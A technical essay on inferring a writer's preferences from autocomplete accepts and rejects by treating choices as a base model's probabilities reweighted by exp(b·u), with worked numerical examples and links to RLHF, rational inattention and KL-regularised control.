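# Inferring a person's preferences from choices by treating them as a reweighted predictive model

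## The model in outline

One way to infer what a person wants from what they chose and what they passed over is to treat them as a reweighted version of a predictive model. The predictive model gives the probability of each thing a person might write or pick next. Options the person wants turn up more often than the predictive model alone predicts, and options they would rather avoid turn up less often. The size of the difference is the estimate of how much they want each option.

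Writing tools supply records of people's choices. When an autocomplete system proposes a continuation, the software logs whether the person accepts it or keeps typing. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) reported that the suggestion model in the code editor Cursor handled more than 400 million requests a day. They trained the model on users' accepts and rejects, and the new version made 21% fewer suggestions with a 28% higher accept rate. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports similar measures for its coding tool, Copilot, along with a count of the characters that users accept and then keep.

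A company can learn from those figures whether users accept its suggestions, but not much about what users want. A programmer might accept a dull, correct line forty times a day and a clever rewrite once a week, yet care far more about the rewrites. People seem to infer each other's preferences fairly well. The psychologists Jern, Lucas and Kemp propose that we do this by inverting a model of how others decide, asking which preferences would have led to the choice we saw. The method here does the same with an explicit formula.

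### From prediction to choice

In machine learning, a "base model" is usually a language model trained only to predict text. Here, the term means any predictive model that gives the probability q(x) of each option x without accounting for this particular person's desires. The options can be single words, whole sentences or kinds of sentence.

Suppose someone is writing a story with a tool that suggests how to go on. Its suggestions fall into three kinds: more description, some dialogue, or a turn in the plot. Going by how stories like this one usually continue, the base model gives description a probability of 0.6, dialogue 0.3 and a plot turn 0.1. After a few hundred suggestions, the continuations that the writer ends up with are 0.3 description, 0.3 dialogue and 0.4 plot turns. (How a string of accepts and rejects produces such shares depends on an acceptance rule, an assumed link between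 a suggestion's desirability and the chance that the person accepts it.)

The model is easiest to explain with odds, the ratio of one option's probability to another's. In the base model, the odds of a plot turn against description are 0.1 to 0.6, or one to six. In the writer's text they are four to three, which is eight times higher. Under the reweighting model, the whole increase reflects what the writer wants.

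The model uses logarithms because they turn multiplication into addition, which is easier to work with. An option's log-probability is the natural logarithm of its probability. It is zero for a certain option and more negative for less likely ones. The three base probabilities have log-probabilities of −0.51, −1.20 and −2.30. To each, the model adds b × u(x), where the desirability u(x) is a number representing how much the person wants option x, and the precision b sets how strongly desirability affects choice.

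To get back to probabilities, one exponentiates each total and divides by the sum of the results. This operation has the name softmax, and it turns any list of scores into probabilities that keep the order of the scores. Written out, the person's probability of choosing x is

P(x) = q(x) exp(b u(x)) / Z

where Z is the sum of q(x) exp(b u(x)) over all the options and makes the probabilities add up to one. The whole procedure is a reweighting: each base probability gets a multiplier, and then everything rescales.

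Dividing P(x) by q(x) and taking logarithms gives b u(x) − ln Z. Since ln Z is the same for every option, it cancels when two options are compared. With b = 1, the log-ratios ln(P/q) can therefore serve directly as desirabilities.

| Continuation | Base probability q | Final share P | P/q | ln(P/q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.69 |
| Dialogue | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| Plot turn | 0.1 | 0.4 | 4 | 1.39 |

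The plot turn comes out 2.08 more desirable than description, and 2.08 is the logarithm of eight, the factor by which the odds moved. Only the differences between the values are meaningful, because adding the same number to all three, such as the 0.69 that would put description at zero, leaves the shares unchanged. We therefore can't conclude from the −0.69 for description that the writer dislikes it, or from the zero for dialogue that the writer is indifferent to it.

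The precision b controls how strongly desirability affects the writer's choices. At b = 0 it has no effect, and the writer follows the base model, with plot turns a tenth of the time. With the three desirabilities fixed, the share of plot turns rises to 0.22 at b = 0.5, 0.4 at b = 1 (the value used in the example), and 0.78 at b = 2. At b = 5 the writer hardly ever picks anything else. Between the extremes the person is soft-rational, meaning that they choose better options more often, but not always. Setting b to 1 in the example is a choice of unit, since b and u enter the formula only as a product. In that unit, one extra point of desirability multiplies an option's odds by about 2.7.

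This model is a strong assumption about people. The arithmetic gives "desirability" values for any two sets of nonzero probabilities over the same options, even if neither set came from a person with wants, so getting these values is no evidence that they measure what someone wants.

### Three simpler readings of the same record

Counting a writer's choices mixes what the writer wants with what is common anyway. The writer's hundred continuations included thirty pieces of description, thirty of dialogue and forty plot turns, so a count puts plot turns narrowly first and ties the other two. Another writer with no particular leanings would produce the three kinds at their base rates of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Counting would make description that writer's favourite by six to one over plot turns, whereas the log-ratios would all be zero, correctly indicating no preference. Counting is most misleading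 for rare options. If a fourth kind of continuation had a base probability of 0.001 and a writer used it one time in a hundred, it would come last in the count even though the writer chose it at ten times the expected rate.

The correction is only as accurate as the base model. If the correct base probability for a plot turn were 0.2 instead of 0.1, its log-ratio would be 0.69, half the value in the table. Counting doesn't have this weakness because it doesn't use a base model.

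Plain softmax choice is a more serious alternative, since it is the standard model in several fields. It has desirabilities and a precision and lacks only the base model, so P(x) is exp(b u(x)) divided by the sum of that term over all the options. Its best-known form for two options is the Bradley–Terry model, which *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) uses for human labellers' choices between two answers. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) describes each user by a set of weights on shared scoring functions and puts the weighted score into a pairwise choice model of this kind, with no term for how likely each answer was to begin with. Economists derive softmax differently. In the models that *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys, people always choose what is best for them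 at that moment, and their choices look random only because the observer can't see everything that affects the decision.

For the story writer, plain softmax puts the plot turn only 0.29 above description (the logarithm of 0.4/0.3), compared with 2.08 in the reweighting model. It also ranks description and dialogue equally, although the writer used description at half the expected rate and dialogue at exactly the expected rate. Plain softmax is in effect the reweighting model with equal base probabilities for all options.

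No amount of data from this one situation can show whether the reweighting model or plain softmax is right, because both reproduce the shares 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 exactly. With b = 1, the plain softmax score for an option is the reweighting model's desirability plus the option's base log-probability, so it combines habit and desire in a single number. The models' predictions differ when the base probabilities change. For example, at the end of a chapter, where stories often turn, the base model might give description 0.2, dialogue 0.3 and a plot turn 0.5. If the writer's desirabilities haven't changed, the reweighting model predicts plot turns 83% of the time, while plain softmax still predicts 40%. But the desirabilities may change too, because somebody who is eager for a plot turn in the middle of a chapter may feel differently at the end of it.

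The right model for a recorded choice depends on how the person made it. When a labeller reads two finished summaries side by side, it is hard to see why the model should give extra weight to the one that is more probable under a language model. But when a person is writing, some continuations come to mind or appear on the screen far more often than others, and a model that ignores this will overestimate how much the person prefers the familiar ones.

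Asking the person is the third alternative, and for many purposes the best first step. A question can reveal things that no record of choices contains, such as why the writer wanted a plot turn or whether they regret it. But people don't always have an answer ready, and what they say can conflict with what they do. The writer might sincerely report that they love description and mostly want more of it. The forum post *Learning (meta-)preferences* argues that if a system assumes the human knows and pursues their true goals, nothing in its design favours stated preferences over revealed ones, or the reverse. Which it favours depends entirely on its model of human rationality. The reweighting formula has the same limitation, since it has no term for what the writer says.

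*From Weights to Words* (2026) combines asking with observing. A person picks one of two options, then sees a few plain-language statements of what the model would infer from that pick, which they can affirm or edit. The procedure fits weights to the choices under a Bradley–Terry model, with a penalty for departing from the values the person endorsed. Someone who picked an option for an incidental reason can say so before the model infers the wrong preference. But the procedure interrupts the person after every choice, which would be hard to tolerate in an autocomplete tool.

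### The formula in alignment writing

The general problem is older than language models. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell tried to recover a reward function, a numerical score for outcomes, from behaviour assumed to be optimal. They found that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. The reweighting model does not assume that people choose optimally, and it adds a base model, so a person's occasional worse choices are evidence of how much better the other options are.

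Every method of this kind relies on an assumption like this. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) calls it the "model of behavior", the relationship between rewards and actions that the algorithm has to invert. The paper considers optimal choice and two softer versions in which better actions are only more likely.

Alignment researchers know this exact formula, with its base model, from reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers train a reward model on people's comparisons of answers, then adjust a language model to earn high reward, with a penalty on its KL divergence from the starting model. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. Rafailov and colleagues write the ideal result as the starting model's probabilities times exp(r/β), rescaled, where r is the reward and β is the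 strength of the penalty, so β corresponds to 1/b. They also solve the formula for the reward, which equals β times the log-ratio of the adjusted model's probabilities to the starting model's, plus a constant. This lets them train a language model on human comparisons without building a separate reward model.

That work uses the tilted distribution to describe the machine, and it models the human labellers' choices with Bradley–Terry, which has no base model. Treating a person as the tilted distribution is a further assumption, and the success of the training method does not justify it.

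Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, come closer to using the formula for measurement. They note that, under mild conditions, one can treat any language model as a reward-trained version of any other and calculate the implied reward. (Their printed inverse has β where it should have 1/β, given their forward formula.) They took Google's small Gemma 2 model as the base and Meta's small Llama 3.2 model as the result, and asked both "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Among the words and word fragments the two models share, "Freedom" had the highest implicit reward, and "Love" came second from last, just above a formatting mark. The calculation in the table above is the same, but with a person's choices in place of Llama's probabilities.

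Raw log-ratios also gave extreme scores to outputs that neither model would produce, because the logarithm of a tiny probability is a large negative number, and a small error in the probability changes it a lot. Multiplying each log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities fixed this and worked well for finding the words on which two models visibly differ, but the result no longer estimates desirability. For the story writer, the weighted scores would be −0.31, 0 and 0.35, so the gap between a plot turn and description would be 0.66 instead of 2.08.

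Other work shares this aim but doesn't use the formula. *Drift* (2025) represents a single user's implicit preferences as a weighted mix of attributes, fits the mix from a few examples, and applies it while the language model generates text, with no retraining. The forum post *LLMs as amplifiers, not assistants* argues that an AI should predict what its user would have produced with more time or resources, as autocomplete does in the simplest case, rather than act as a separate helper with its own character. The post's author sees a safety advantage in this approach because what the user would have done is a fact about the world that a prediction can get right or wrong. The proposed AI would use the current state of the work and the user's "volition", which it would infer from their instructions, the state of the work or patterns in past interactions.

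The post doesn't say how to compute volition from past interactions, but the desirability term is one candidate. A tool that only predicts from the writer's final shares would keep offering plot turns 40% of the time. If it separated u from q, it could also work out what the writer would probably choose at the end of the chapter, or offer plot turns more often than the writer has ever used them, on the assumption that the writer would like more.

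## Why desirability is added to log-probability

The reweighting formula adds a multiple of desirability to an option's log-probability. Adding it to the probability itself would be just as easy, so the use of the logarithm has to be justified. Researchers in economics, control theory and machine learning have justified it from different assumptions about how people or machines choose. They reach the same formula, but u means something different in each field.

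### A cost for departing from the base model

Suppose the writer picks probabilities P for the three kinds of continuation and wants the expected desirability, the sum of P(x) u(x), to be high. With no other constraint, the writer would put all the probability on the best option. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) calls the same outcome in language models "distribution collapse", and notes that it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, because repeating the single best text gives the highest expected reward. The story writer doesn't always choose the best option, and uses plot turns only four times in ten.

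One explanation is that departing from the base model costs something. If the cost is proportional to the KL divergence of P from q, the writer maximises

J(P) = Σ P(x) u(x) − (1/b) Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/q(x))

The second sum is the KL divergence, and 1/b is the price of each unit of it.

To find the best P, write P\*(x) for the reweighted distribution, for which b u(x) = ln(P\*(x)/q(x)) + ln Z. Substituting this for u in the first sum, the terms in q cancel, leaving

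J(P) = (1/b) ln Z − (1/b) Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/P\*(x))

The first term doesn't depend on P. The remaining sum is the KL divergence of P from P\*, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are the same. The reweighted distribution P\* is therefore the unique best choice. Ortega (2026) gives this form of the proof in *Notes on the Reward Representation of Posterior Updates* and calls the underlying structure classical.

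The table compares three ways the story writer could choose. With b = 1 and the desirability of description set to zero, dialogue has a desirability of 0.69 and a plot turn has one of 2.08.

| Way of choosing | Expected desirability | Cost of departure | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the base model | 0.42 | 0 | 0.42 |
| The writer's shares (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) | 1.04 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| Always a plot turn | 2.08 | 2.30 | −0.22 |

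Always choosing plot turns is worse than having no preferences, because the penalty for making a one-in-ten event certain is larger than the desirability gained. The penalty for the writer's actual departure from the base rates is exactly 0.5 bits, or about 0.35 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Three tenths of the choices are description, chosen at half its base rate, and each contributes −1 bit. Four tenths are plot turns, chosen at four times their base rate, and each contributes 2 bits. The total is −0.3 + 0.8 = 0.5 bits.

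Bits also roughly measure how much a person adds by selecting. *Adding Bits Beats AI Slop*, an essay by the writer Gwern, counts the bits that went into one AI-generated illustration of an eye in a jar. Picking the best of four samples adds under two bits, since log₂ 4 = 2, and five to ten rounds of this add under 20. A prompt of about eight words adds under 20 more. With personalisation, a style reference and some editing, the total is under 65. These are upper bounds, because people's choices are partly predictable. KL divergence gives a smaller number for the same selection. If someone consistently takes their favourite of four random samples, the distribution of their picks diverges from the generator's by ln 4 − 3/4 nats, or about 0.92 bits. At half a bit per choice, the story writer's hundred continuations add up to 50 bits.

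The logarithm in the formula comes from using KL divergence to penalise differences between P and q. If squared differences were penalised instead, the same optimisation would add desirability to the probability itself, as long as no probability fell below zero. An extra point of desirability would then raise the probability of a rare option and a common one by the same number of percentage points, whereas with KL divergence it multiplies the odds of each by the same factor.

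In this derivation, u measures desirability on the same scale as the cost. *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* uses the same trade-off, reward minus λ times the KL divergence from a default way of acting, and describes λ as converting the cost of control into units of reward.

The split between what a writer wants and what the writer finds difficult is partly a matter of convention. The objective J(P) can also be written as the expected value of u(x) + (1/b) ln q(x), plus 1/b times the entropy of P, a measure of how varied the choices are. Counting choices therefore can't distinguish a writer who finds unusual continuations difficult from one who has no such difficulty but enjoys typical text and variety.

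### Costly attention

The theory of rational inattention helps justify the KL cost by treating it as the cost of information. *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (Matějka and McKay, 2015) models a person who doesn't know how good each option is in the present situation but has beliefs about it from experience. Before choosing, this person can investigate in any way they like, at a cost of λ for each unit of uncertainty removed. They then take whichever option looks best. Matějka and McKay motivate this cost by imagining that the person asks a series of yes-or-no questions, each of which has a cost.

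It never makes sense to gather information that won't change the choice, so in the best strategy each option goes with a single state of belief. The cost then depends only on how closely the choices track the situation. It equals λ times the average KL divergence between the person's choice probabilities in each situation and their average choice probabilities over all situations. This is the departure cost from before, with the person's own average as the base model. The best strategy gives each option a probability proportional to its default probability times exp(v/λ), where v is the option's true payoff in this situation. This is the same form as before, with v in place of u and 1/λ in place of b.

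Unlike a language model's probabilities, these defaults are the rates at which the person takes each option on average, and they follow from the person's prior beliefs and how hard it is to get information. Suppose a writer uses plot turns 40% of the time in the slowest quarter of scenes and almost never elsewhere. Their default is about 0.1, and the fourfold increase in slow scenes shows how much better a plot turn is there than usual. Another writer, who uses plot turns 40% of the time in every scene, has a default of 0.4, and the formula gives equal payoffs for all three kinds of continuation because the default already includes that writer's steady taste for plot turns. With a base model trained on other people's stories, that taste would be part of u instead. Strictly, justifying the method by rational inattention requires a base model of this particular writer's average behaviour.

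A person's habitual choices can also differ from the options they are usually offered. Engh (2025), in *Rational Inattention to States and Choice Characteristics*, extends the theory to people who also have to work out which option is which. Choices shift towards commonly available options when options are hard to identify, and towards what the person usually does across situations when the situation is hard to learn. For someone using autocomplete, the first effect would favour the kinds of continuation the tool shows most often.

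The default probabilities also solve an old problem with plain softmax. Suppose a traveller is equally likely to choose a train or a red bus, and the company adds a blue bus that is identical except for colour. Plain softmax gives each option a third, so the probability of taking the train falls from a half to a third. Matějka and McKay credit this type of objection to Debreu in 1960, and show that a rationally inattentive person who knows the buses are equivalent ignores the duplicate. The reweighting formula behaves the same way if the base model divides the bus's probability between the two colours, since two halves with the same multiplier add up to the original. In text, the same plot turn can be worded in many ways. A language model spreads its probability over the wordings, whereas plain softmax would make the plot turn more likely with each paraphrase added.

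Matějka and McKay also show that, with at least three options in use, choices fit the formula if and only if they meet two conditions, whatever the person's reasons. First, the odds between two options must not depend on what the other options would lead to. Second, if two options would lead to the same result, the odds between them must not depend on what that result is. For the story writer, the second condition means that whenever description and a plot turn would serve the story equally well or equally badly, the odds between them should return to six to one.

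Adding the same amount to every payoff changes nothing here either, even if the amount is random. *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026), which combines this theory with the random-utility approach, proves this for any common shift of finite average size. For example, if a good mood makes every continuation more pleasing by the same amount, the writer gains nothing by finding out how good the mood is.

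### Noise at the moment of choice

In a random-utility model, each option x gets the score ln q(x) + b u(x) plus a random amount that changes from one occasion to the next, and the writer takes the option with the highest total. If the random amounts are independent draws from the standard extreme value distribution, the choice probabilities are exactly those of the reweighting formula. This derivation needs no penalty for departing from q or for acquiring information.

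We can see why by giving each option an alarm clock that rings at a random time, at an average rate of q(x) exp(b u(x)), and having the writer take the option whose clock rings first. The chance that a given clock rings first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates, which is the formula. If we score each option by minus the logarithm of its ringing time, the earliest ring gets the highest score, and the randomness in the scores has exactly the extreme value distribution.

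In this model ln q(x) is an offset, a term whose coefficient is fixed at one instead of estimated from data. It's not obvious why a person's score for a continuation should include the logarithm of how common such continuations are. One answer is that many candidates come to mind. Suppose the writer thinks of a hundred, in proportion to the base model: 60 of description, 30 of dialogue and 10 plot turns. Each candidate has its own clock, with a multiplier of one for description, two for dialogue and eight for a plot turn. The combined rates are then 60, 60 and 80 out of 200, which gives the writer's shares of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. Description does well here only because it has sixty chances to be the candidate that happens to appeal. This account includes no penalty for departing from habit, and u measures only how much the writer likes each kind on average, relative to the size of the momentary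 variation.

The weak point is the assumed shape of the noise. Plain softmax follows from independent, additive noise only if the noise has the extreme value distribution, and Matějka and McKay say there is no clear economic or psychological justification for assuming it does. With normally distributed noise, the benefit of having more candidates would grow more slowly, and ln q(x) would no longer enter with a coefficient of one. The fitted desirabilities would then partly correct for the wrong assumption about the noise.

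Rational inattention and random utility also make different predictions about adding an option to a menu. In any random-utility model, the new option cannot make an existing one more likely to be chosen. Matějka and McKay show that it can for a rationally inattentive person, because the new option changes what is worth finding out.

### Desirability as evidence

Bayes' rule also multiplies and rescales probabilities. The posterior probability of x is its prior probability times the probability of the observation if x is true, divided by a constant. In logarithms, the log-posterior is the log-prior plus the log-likelihood, minus a constant, so if the base model is the prior, b u(x) takes the place of the log-likelihood. Korbak and colleagues interpret the KL-penalised training of language models this way, treating the exponentiated reward, exp(r/β), as evidence that updates the original model.

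Suppose the writer drafts continuations by following the base model, then filters them, keeping one description in eight, one piece of dialogue in four and every plot turn. The writer keeps a quarter of all drafts, and the kept drafts are 0.3 description, 0.3 dialogue and 0.4 plot turns. The observation is that the writer kept the draft, which is eight times as probable for a plot turn as for a description. The natural log of eight is 2.08, the same value as before.

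For a single situation, one can always make up an observation that produces the reweighted distribution, so the evidence reading explains something only if the observation is something real that the person learned. Ortega states this as an additional assumption, "posterior identification", which requires the reweighted distribution to be an ordinary conditional probability within one fixed joint distribution over all the variables. KL-penalised choice doesn't guarantee this. If the assumption holds, b u(x), with its constant properly set, equals the logarithm of P(x given the information) divided by q(x), a log-evidence ratio. For the story writer, the three values are −1, 0 and 2 bits.

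Under this reading the constant is no longer arbitrary, because the base probabilities times the exponentiated evidence must add up to one. The log-ratios −0.69, 0 and 1.39 meet this condition, giving products of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. If all three values were shifted to put description at zero, the products would add up to two. Fixing the constant still doesn't reveal the absolute level of any underlying reward, as Ortega points out. Precision also takes on a new meaning, because doubling b has the same effect as receiving the same evidence twice from independent sources.

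Evidence in this sense need not involve wanting anything. The writer may have an outline, which the base model has never seen, that promises a murder by page ten. If the writer puts in a plot turn on page nine, the log-ratio is large and positive because the writer knows something about how this story continues. Ortega uses the extra assumption to draw a general conclusion for economics, that a person's apparent payoffs would be informational and could not vary independently of beliefs. A further assumption is that value depends only on what the person knows, not on the order in which they learned it, so order effects in real choices would violate it.

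### Words and whole texts

So far the writer has chosen among whole continuations, but autocomplete works a few words at a time, and a word can be worth choosing for what it leads to. *Efficient computation of optimal actions* (Todorov, 2009) solves a general version of this problem. An agent moves through a series of states. By default it follows "passive dynamics", which are the base model's probabilities for each next state. It can choose any other probabilities, but it can't move to a state that the passive dynamics rule out. At every step it incurs a penalty for the state it is in, plus a penalty equal to the KL divergence of its chosen probabilities from the passive ones.

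In Todorov's simplest example, an agent receives a penalty of 1 if a coin lands heads and none if it lands tails. The agent can bias the coin, but the KL divergence from a fair coin is added to the expected penalty. Leaving the coin fair gives a total of 0.5, and forcing tails every time gives 0.69, all from KL divergence. The total is lowest, at 0.38, when the probability of heads is 0.27.

With many steps, the agent also has to count future costs. Let v(x) be the total expected cost from state x onwards if the agent acts as well as possible. Todorov calls z(x) = exp(−v(x)) the "desirability function". Lecture slides by Todorov (2014), *Linearly-Solvable Stochastic Optimal Control Problems*, go through the algebra. The quantity to minimise at each step turns out to be a KL divergence plus terms that the agent can't affect, just as in the one-step case. The best probability for each next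 state is therefore its passive probability times its z, rescaled. Working backwards from the end, the z of a state is exp(−its own cost) times the average z of the states that follow it under the passive dynamics. This equation is linear in z, so a computer can solve it directly, with no search over possible actions. (Todorov also runs the model backwards, to infer costs from observed behaviour.)

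The name "desirability" may cause confusion because Todorov's desirability, z(x), is a multiplier, whereas u is a logarithm, so ln z(x) corresponds to b u(x). z(x) also includes everything that may follow x, as a two-word text shows.

The base model gives the first words A and B a probability of 0.5 each. The text then ends well or otherwise. A good ending follows A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. The writer wants a good ending, which multiplies a text's weight by 4 (a desirability of 1.39 at b = 1), and has no interest in whether the text begins with A or B. The weight of each first word is the average multiplier of what follows it:

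- A: 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 1 = 3.7
- B: 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.3

Since A and B are equally likely to begin with, the writer chooses A with probability 3.7/5, or 74%. The writer chooses A more often only as a way to reach the ending. Someone who looked only at first words would compute a log-ratio difference of ln(3.7/1.3), about 1.05, and mistake it for a preference for A itself.

Reweighting each step in turn gives the same probabilities as reweighting whole texts once. The probability of A followed by a good ending is (0.5 × 3.7/2.5) × (0.9 × 4/3.7), where 2.5 and 3.7 make each step's probabilities add up to one. The two 3.7s cancel, leaving 0.45 × 4/2.5, or 0.72, which is the text's base probability times its multiplier, rescaled once. The same cancellation happens in texts of any length. *On Entropy Regularized Path Integral Control for Trajectory Optimization* proves that applying the KL penalty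 at each step leads to the same behaviour as applying it once to the entire path. In the example, the penalty is 0.12 nats for the first word and 0.07 on average for the ending, which add up to 0.19, the divergence between the two distributions over whole texts.

A tool could more simply give each word a fixed bonus based on how much the writer wants that word, but this isn't the same as reweighting whole texts. A and B would get no bonus, and a good ending would get 1.39 when the tool reached it.

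| Text | Base model | Whole texts reweighted | Fixed bonus per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, good ending | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.49 |
| A, other ending | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| B, good ending | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| B, other ending | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.35 |

With fixed bonuses, the writer starts with A and B equally often and reaches a good ending 64% of the time instead of 80%. The bonuses also affect equally good texts differently. They roughly triple the probability of a good ending after B but raise it by only 8% after A.

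The difference comes from rescaling. The bonus method rescales after every word, dividing by 3.7 after A and by 1.3 after B, which erases the information that made A the better start. Whole-text reweighting divides every text by the same 2.5. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves that, in a related case where every probability is raised to a power, the two methods agree only if the product of the step-by-step divisors is the same for every text.

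Raising probabilities to a power is the special case of the reweighting formula in which the person wants whatever is typical. If u(x) is ln q(x), the weight is q(x) to the power 1 + b. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, say it is a common misconception that sharpening each word's probabilities separately has the same effect, and give a counterexample with two-letter texts. The base probabilities are 0 for aa, 0.40 for ab, and 0.25 each for ba and bb. (They add up to 0.9, but only the ratios matter.) Squaring the probabilities of whole texts favours a as the first letter, with a weight of 0.16 against 0.125 for b. Squaring the first letter's own probability favours b instead, by 0.25 to 0.16, because b has more total probability, though it is split between two texts that are each less probable than ab. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*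 (2026) makes the general point that sharpening whole texts, compared with sharpening word by word, favours words whose probability is concentrated on a few continuations. Choosing a single word as whole-text sharpening would therefore requires knowing what follows each candidate.

Word-by-word generation can work if each word's score takes into account what may follow. In *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) prove that the right multiplier for a partial text is the average final multiplier over the ways the base model might complete it. The 3.7 and 1.3 were calculated this way. Real texts have far too many possible completions to add up, so they train a model to estimate the average. *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, by Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), establishes an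 exact one-to-one correspondence between models that generate word by word and models that score whole texts. A word-by-word model can therefore represent preferences over whole texts, but its score for each word will mix liking for the word with liking for its likely consequences.

Goals also combine simply, but on the multiplier scale. In *Compositionality of optimal control laws*, Todorov shows that if the final multiplier is a weighted sum of simpler ones, then so is every earlier z. In the two-word example, the chance of a good ending is 0.9 after A and 0.1 after B. If the writer came to want good endings more, and their multiplier rose from 4 to 10, the new weights would be 10 × 0.9 + 0.1 = 9.1 for A and 10 × 0.1 + 0.9 = 1.9 for B, and A's share would rise to 83%.

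Whether people look ahead like this is an empirical question. The last column of the table might better describe a writer who composes one word at a time without a plan. If a tool shows the writer the entire continuation before they decide, they can judge the ending without predicting it.

### A want, a saving or evidence

All these derivations give the same equation for a single choice, but they differ in what the story writer's 2.08 in favour of plot turns measures. With a departure cost or random utility, it measures a want. With costly attention, it measures a payoff specific to this situation, beyond the tastes already in the writer's default. With Bayes' rule, it measures information. The 2012 paper *What is value—accumulated reward or evidence?* raises this question in its title.

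The term u could also reflect saved effort. The base model gives plot turns a probability of 0.1 because writers seldom produce them, perhaps because they are hard to write. If a tool lets the writer insert a finished plot turn with one keypress, most of that difficulty disappears, but the base probability stays the same. The writer may then accept more plot turns than the base model predicts without liking them any more than before, which would raise u.

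Changing the circumstances can help distinguish these explanations. If giving the writer more time to read each suggestion moves their choices further from the base model, with no change in taste, limited attention becomes more plausible. If the preference for plot turns disappears when the writer has to type every continuation in full, the writer was largely choosing them to save effort. To test whether the choices reflect information that the base model lacked, one can give it the outline the writer was working from and recalculate the log-ratios. If the 2.08 falls to nearly zero, the choices mostly reflected such information. If it barely moves, the outline doesn't explain the choices, although the writer may know other things that nobody has written down.

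## What an accept or a reject reveals

An autocomplete log records suggestions and whether the story writer accepted each one. It doesn't record the writer's desirabilities or everything they wrote. Suppose the tool shows 500 suggestions at the base model's rates: 300 pieces of description, 150 of dialogue and 50 plot turns. The writer accepts 30, 30 and 40 of them, or 10%, 20% and 80%. The shares among the 100 accepted suggestions are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, as before. We need an acceptance rule to infer desirabilities from these counts, and three plausible rules give three different answers.

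### Three acceptance rules

Under the exponential rule, the chance of accepting a suggestion is proportional to its exponentiated desirability:

A(x) = c exp(b u(x))

where c is a constant small enough to keep every A(x) at or below one. If the tool shows option x with probability s(x), the chance that the next suggestion is x and the writer accepts it is s(x) × c exp(b u(x)). Dividing by the sum of this product over all options gives the share of x among accepted suggestions. The constant c cancels, leaving

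s(x) exp(b u(x)) / Σ s(y) exp(b u(y))

If the tool draws its suggestions from the base model, s equals q and this is exactly the reweighting formula. A writer who follows the exponential rule and keeps asking until they accept a suggestion will produce reweighted text without computing any probabilities.

Statisticians call this procedure rejection sampling and use it to draw from a distribution that they can evaluate but can't sample directly. *Distribution Matching Evolutionary Algorithms for Rare Event Sampling* (2026) describes drawing from an easier proposal distribution and accepting each draw with probability target/(M × proposal), where M is large enough that this never exceeds one. For the writer, target/proposal is P/q, which is 0.5, 1 or 4 in the first table. The writer accepts one suggestion in five overall, so M is 5, and dividing the three ratios by 5 gives back the acceptance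 rates of 10%, 20% and 80%.

Under the exponential rule with b = 1, the difference in desirability between two options is the natural log of the ratio of their acceptance rates. This puts dialogue ln 2 = 0.69 above description and a plot turn ln 8 = 2.08 above description, the same values as before.

The rule breaks down when it predicts an acceptance rate above 100%. If the writer's desire for plot turns grew by one point, the formula would put their acceptance rate at 217%. The writer would actually accept all of them, and plot turns would make up 45% of accepted suggestions instead of the 64% that reweighting predicts. Lowering c would avoid this, but the writer would then accept fewer suggestions of every kind. For long texts, the acceptance rate would become implausibly low. If the writer is a thousand times likelier than the base model to produce a particular page, M must be at least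 a thousand, and the writer would accept at most one suggestion in a thousand.

The logistic rule avoids the ceiling. The writer weighs each suggestion against a fixed threshold t, and accepts with probability

A(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(t − b u(x)))

so the logarithm of the odds of acceptance is b u(x) − t. This is a soft-rational choice between the suggestion and one fixed outcome, such as dismissing it and carrying on. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) uses the same formula for a person supervising a robot, who can let it continue or switch it off. There the value of the halted robot is the threshold.

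The writer's odds of accepting are 1 to 9 for description, 1 to 4 for dialogue and 4 to 1 for a plot turn. Under the logistic rule, dialogue is ln 2.25 = 0.81 above description, and a plot turn is ln 36 = 3.58 above description. The logistic rule also places each kind relative to the threshold, with description 2.20 below it and a plot turn 1.39 above it. The exponential rule has no threshold, so it can't give these positions.

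Under the competition rule, a suggestion competes with everything else the writer might write, and the writer accepts it with probability P(x), given by the reweighting formula. If a suggestion has a base probability of 0.2 and the writer accepts it half the time, the base odds are one to four and the acceptance odds are even, so the suggestion has an advantage of ln 4 ≈ 1.39 over all the alternatives combined. At the same acceptance rate, a base probability of 0.5 would indicate no advantage, and one of 0.01 would indicate an advantage of 4.60. The logistic rule would put all three suggestions exactly at the threshold, because the writer accepts each of them half the time.

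For the story writer, the competition rule divides each acceptance rate by the base probability before taking logarithms.

| Continuation | Shown | Accepted | Exponential | Logistic | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description | 300 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dialogue | 150 | 30 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 1.39 |
| Plot turn | 50 | 40 | 2.08 | 3.58 | 3.87 |

The order is the same in every column here, but the gap between a plot turn and description nearly doubles across the columns. No single change of scale turns one column into another, so the columns differ in more than their units.

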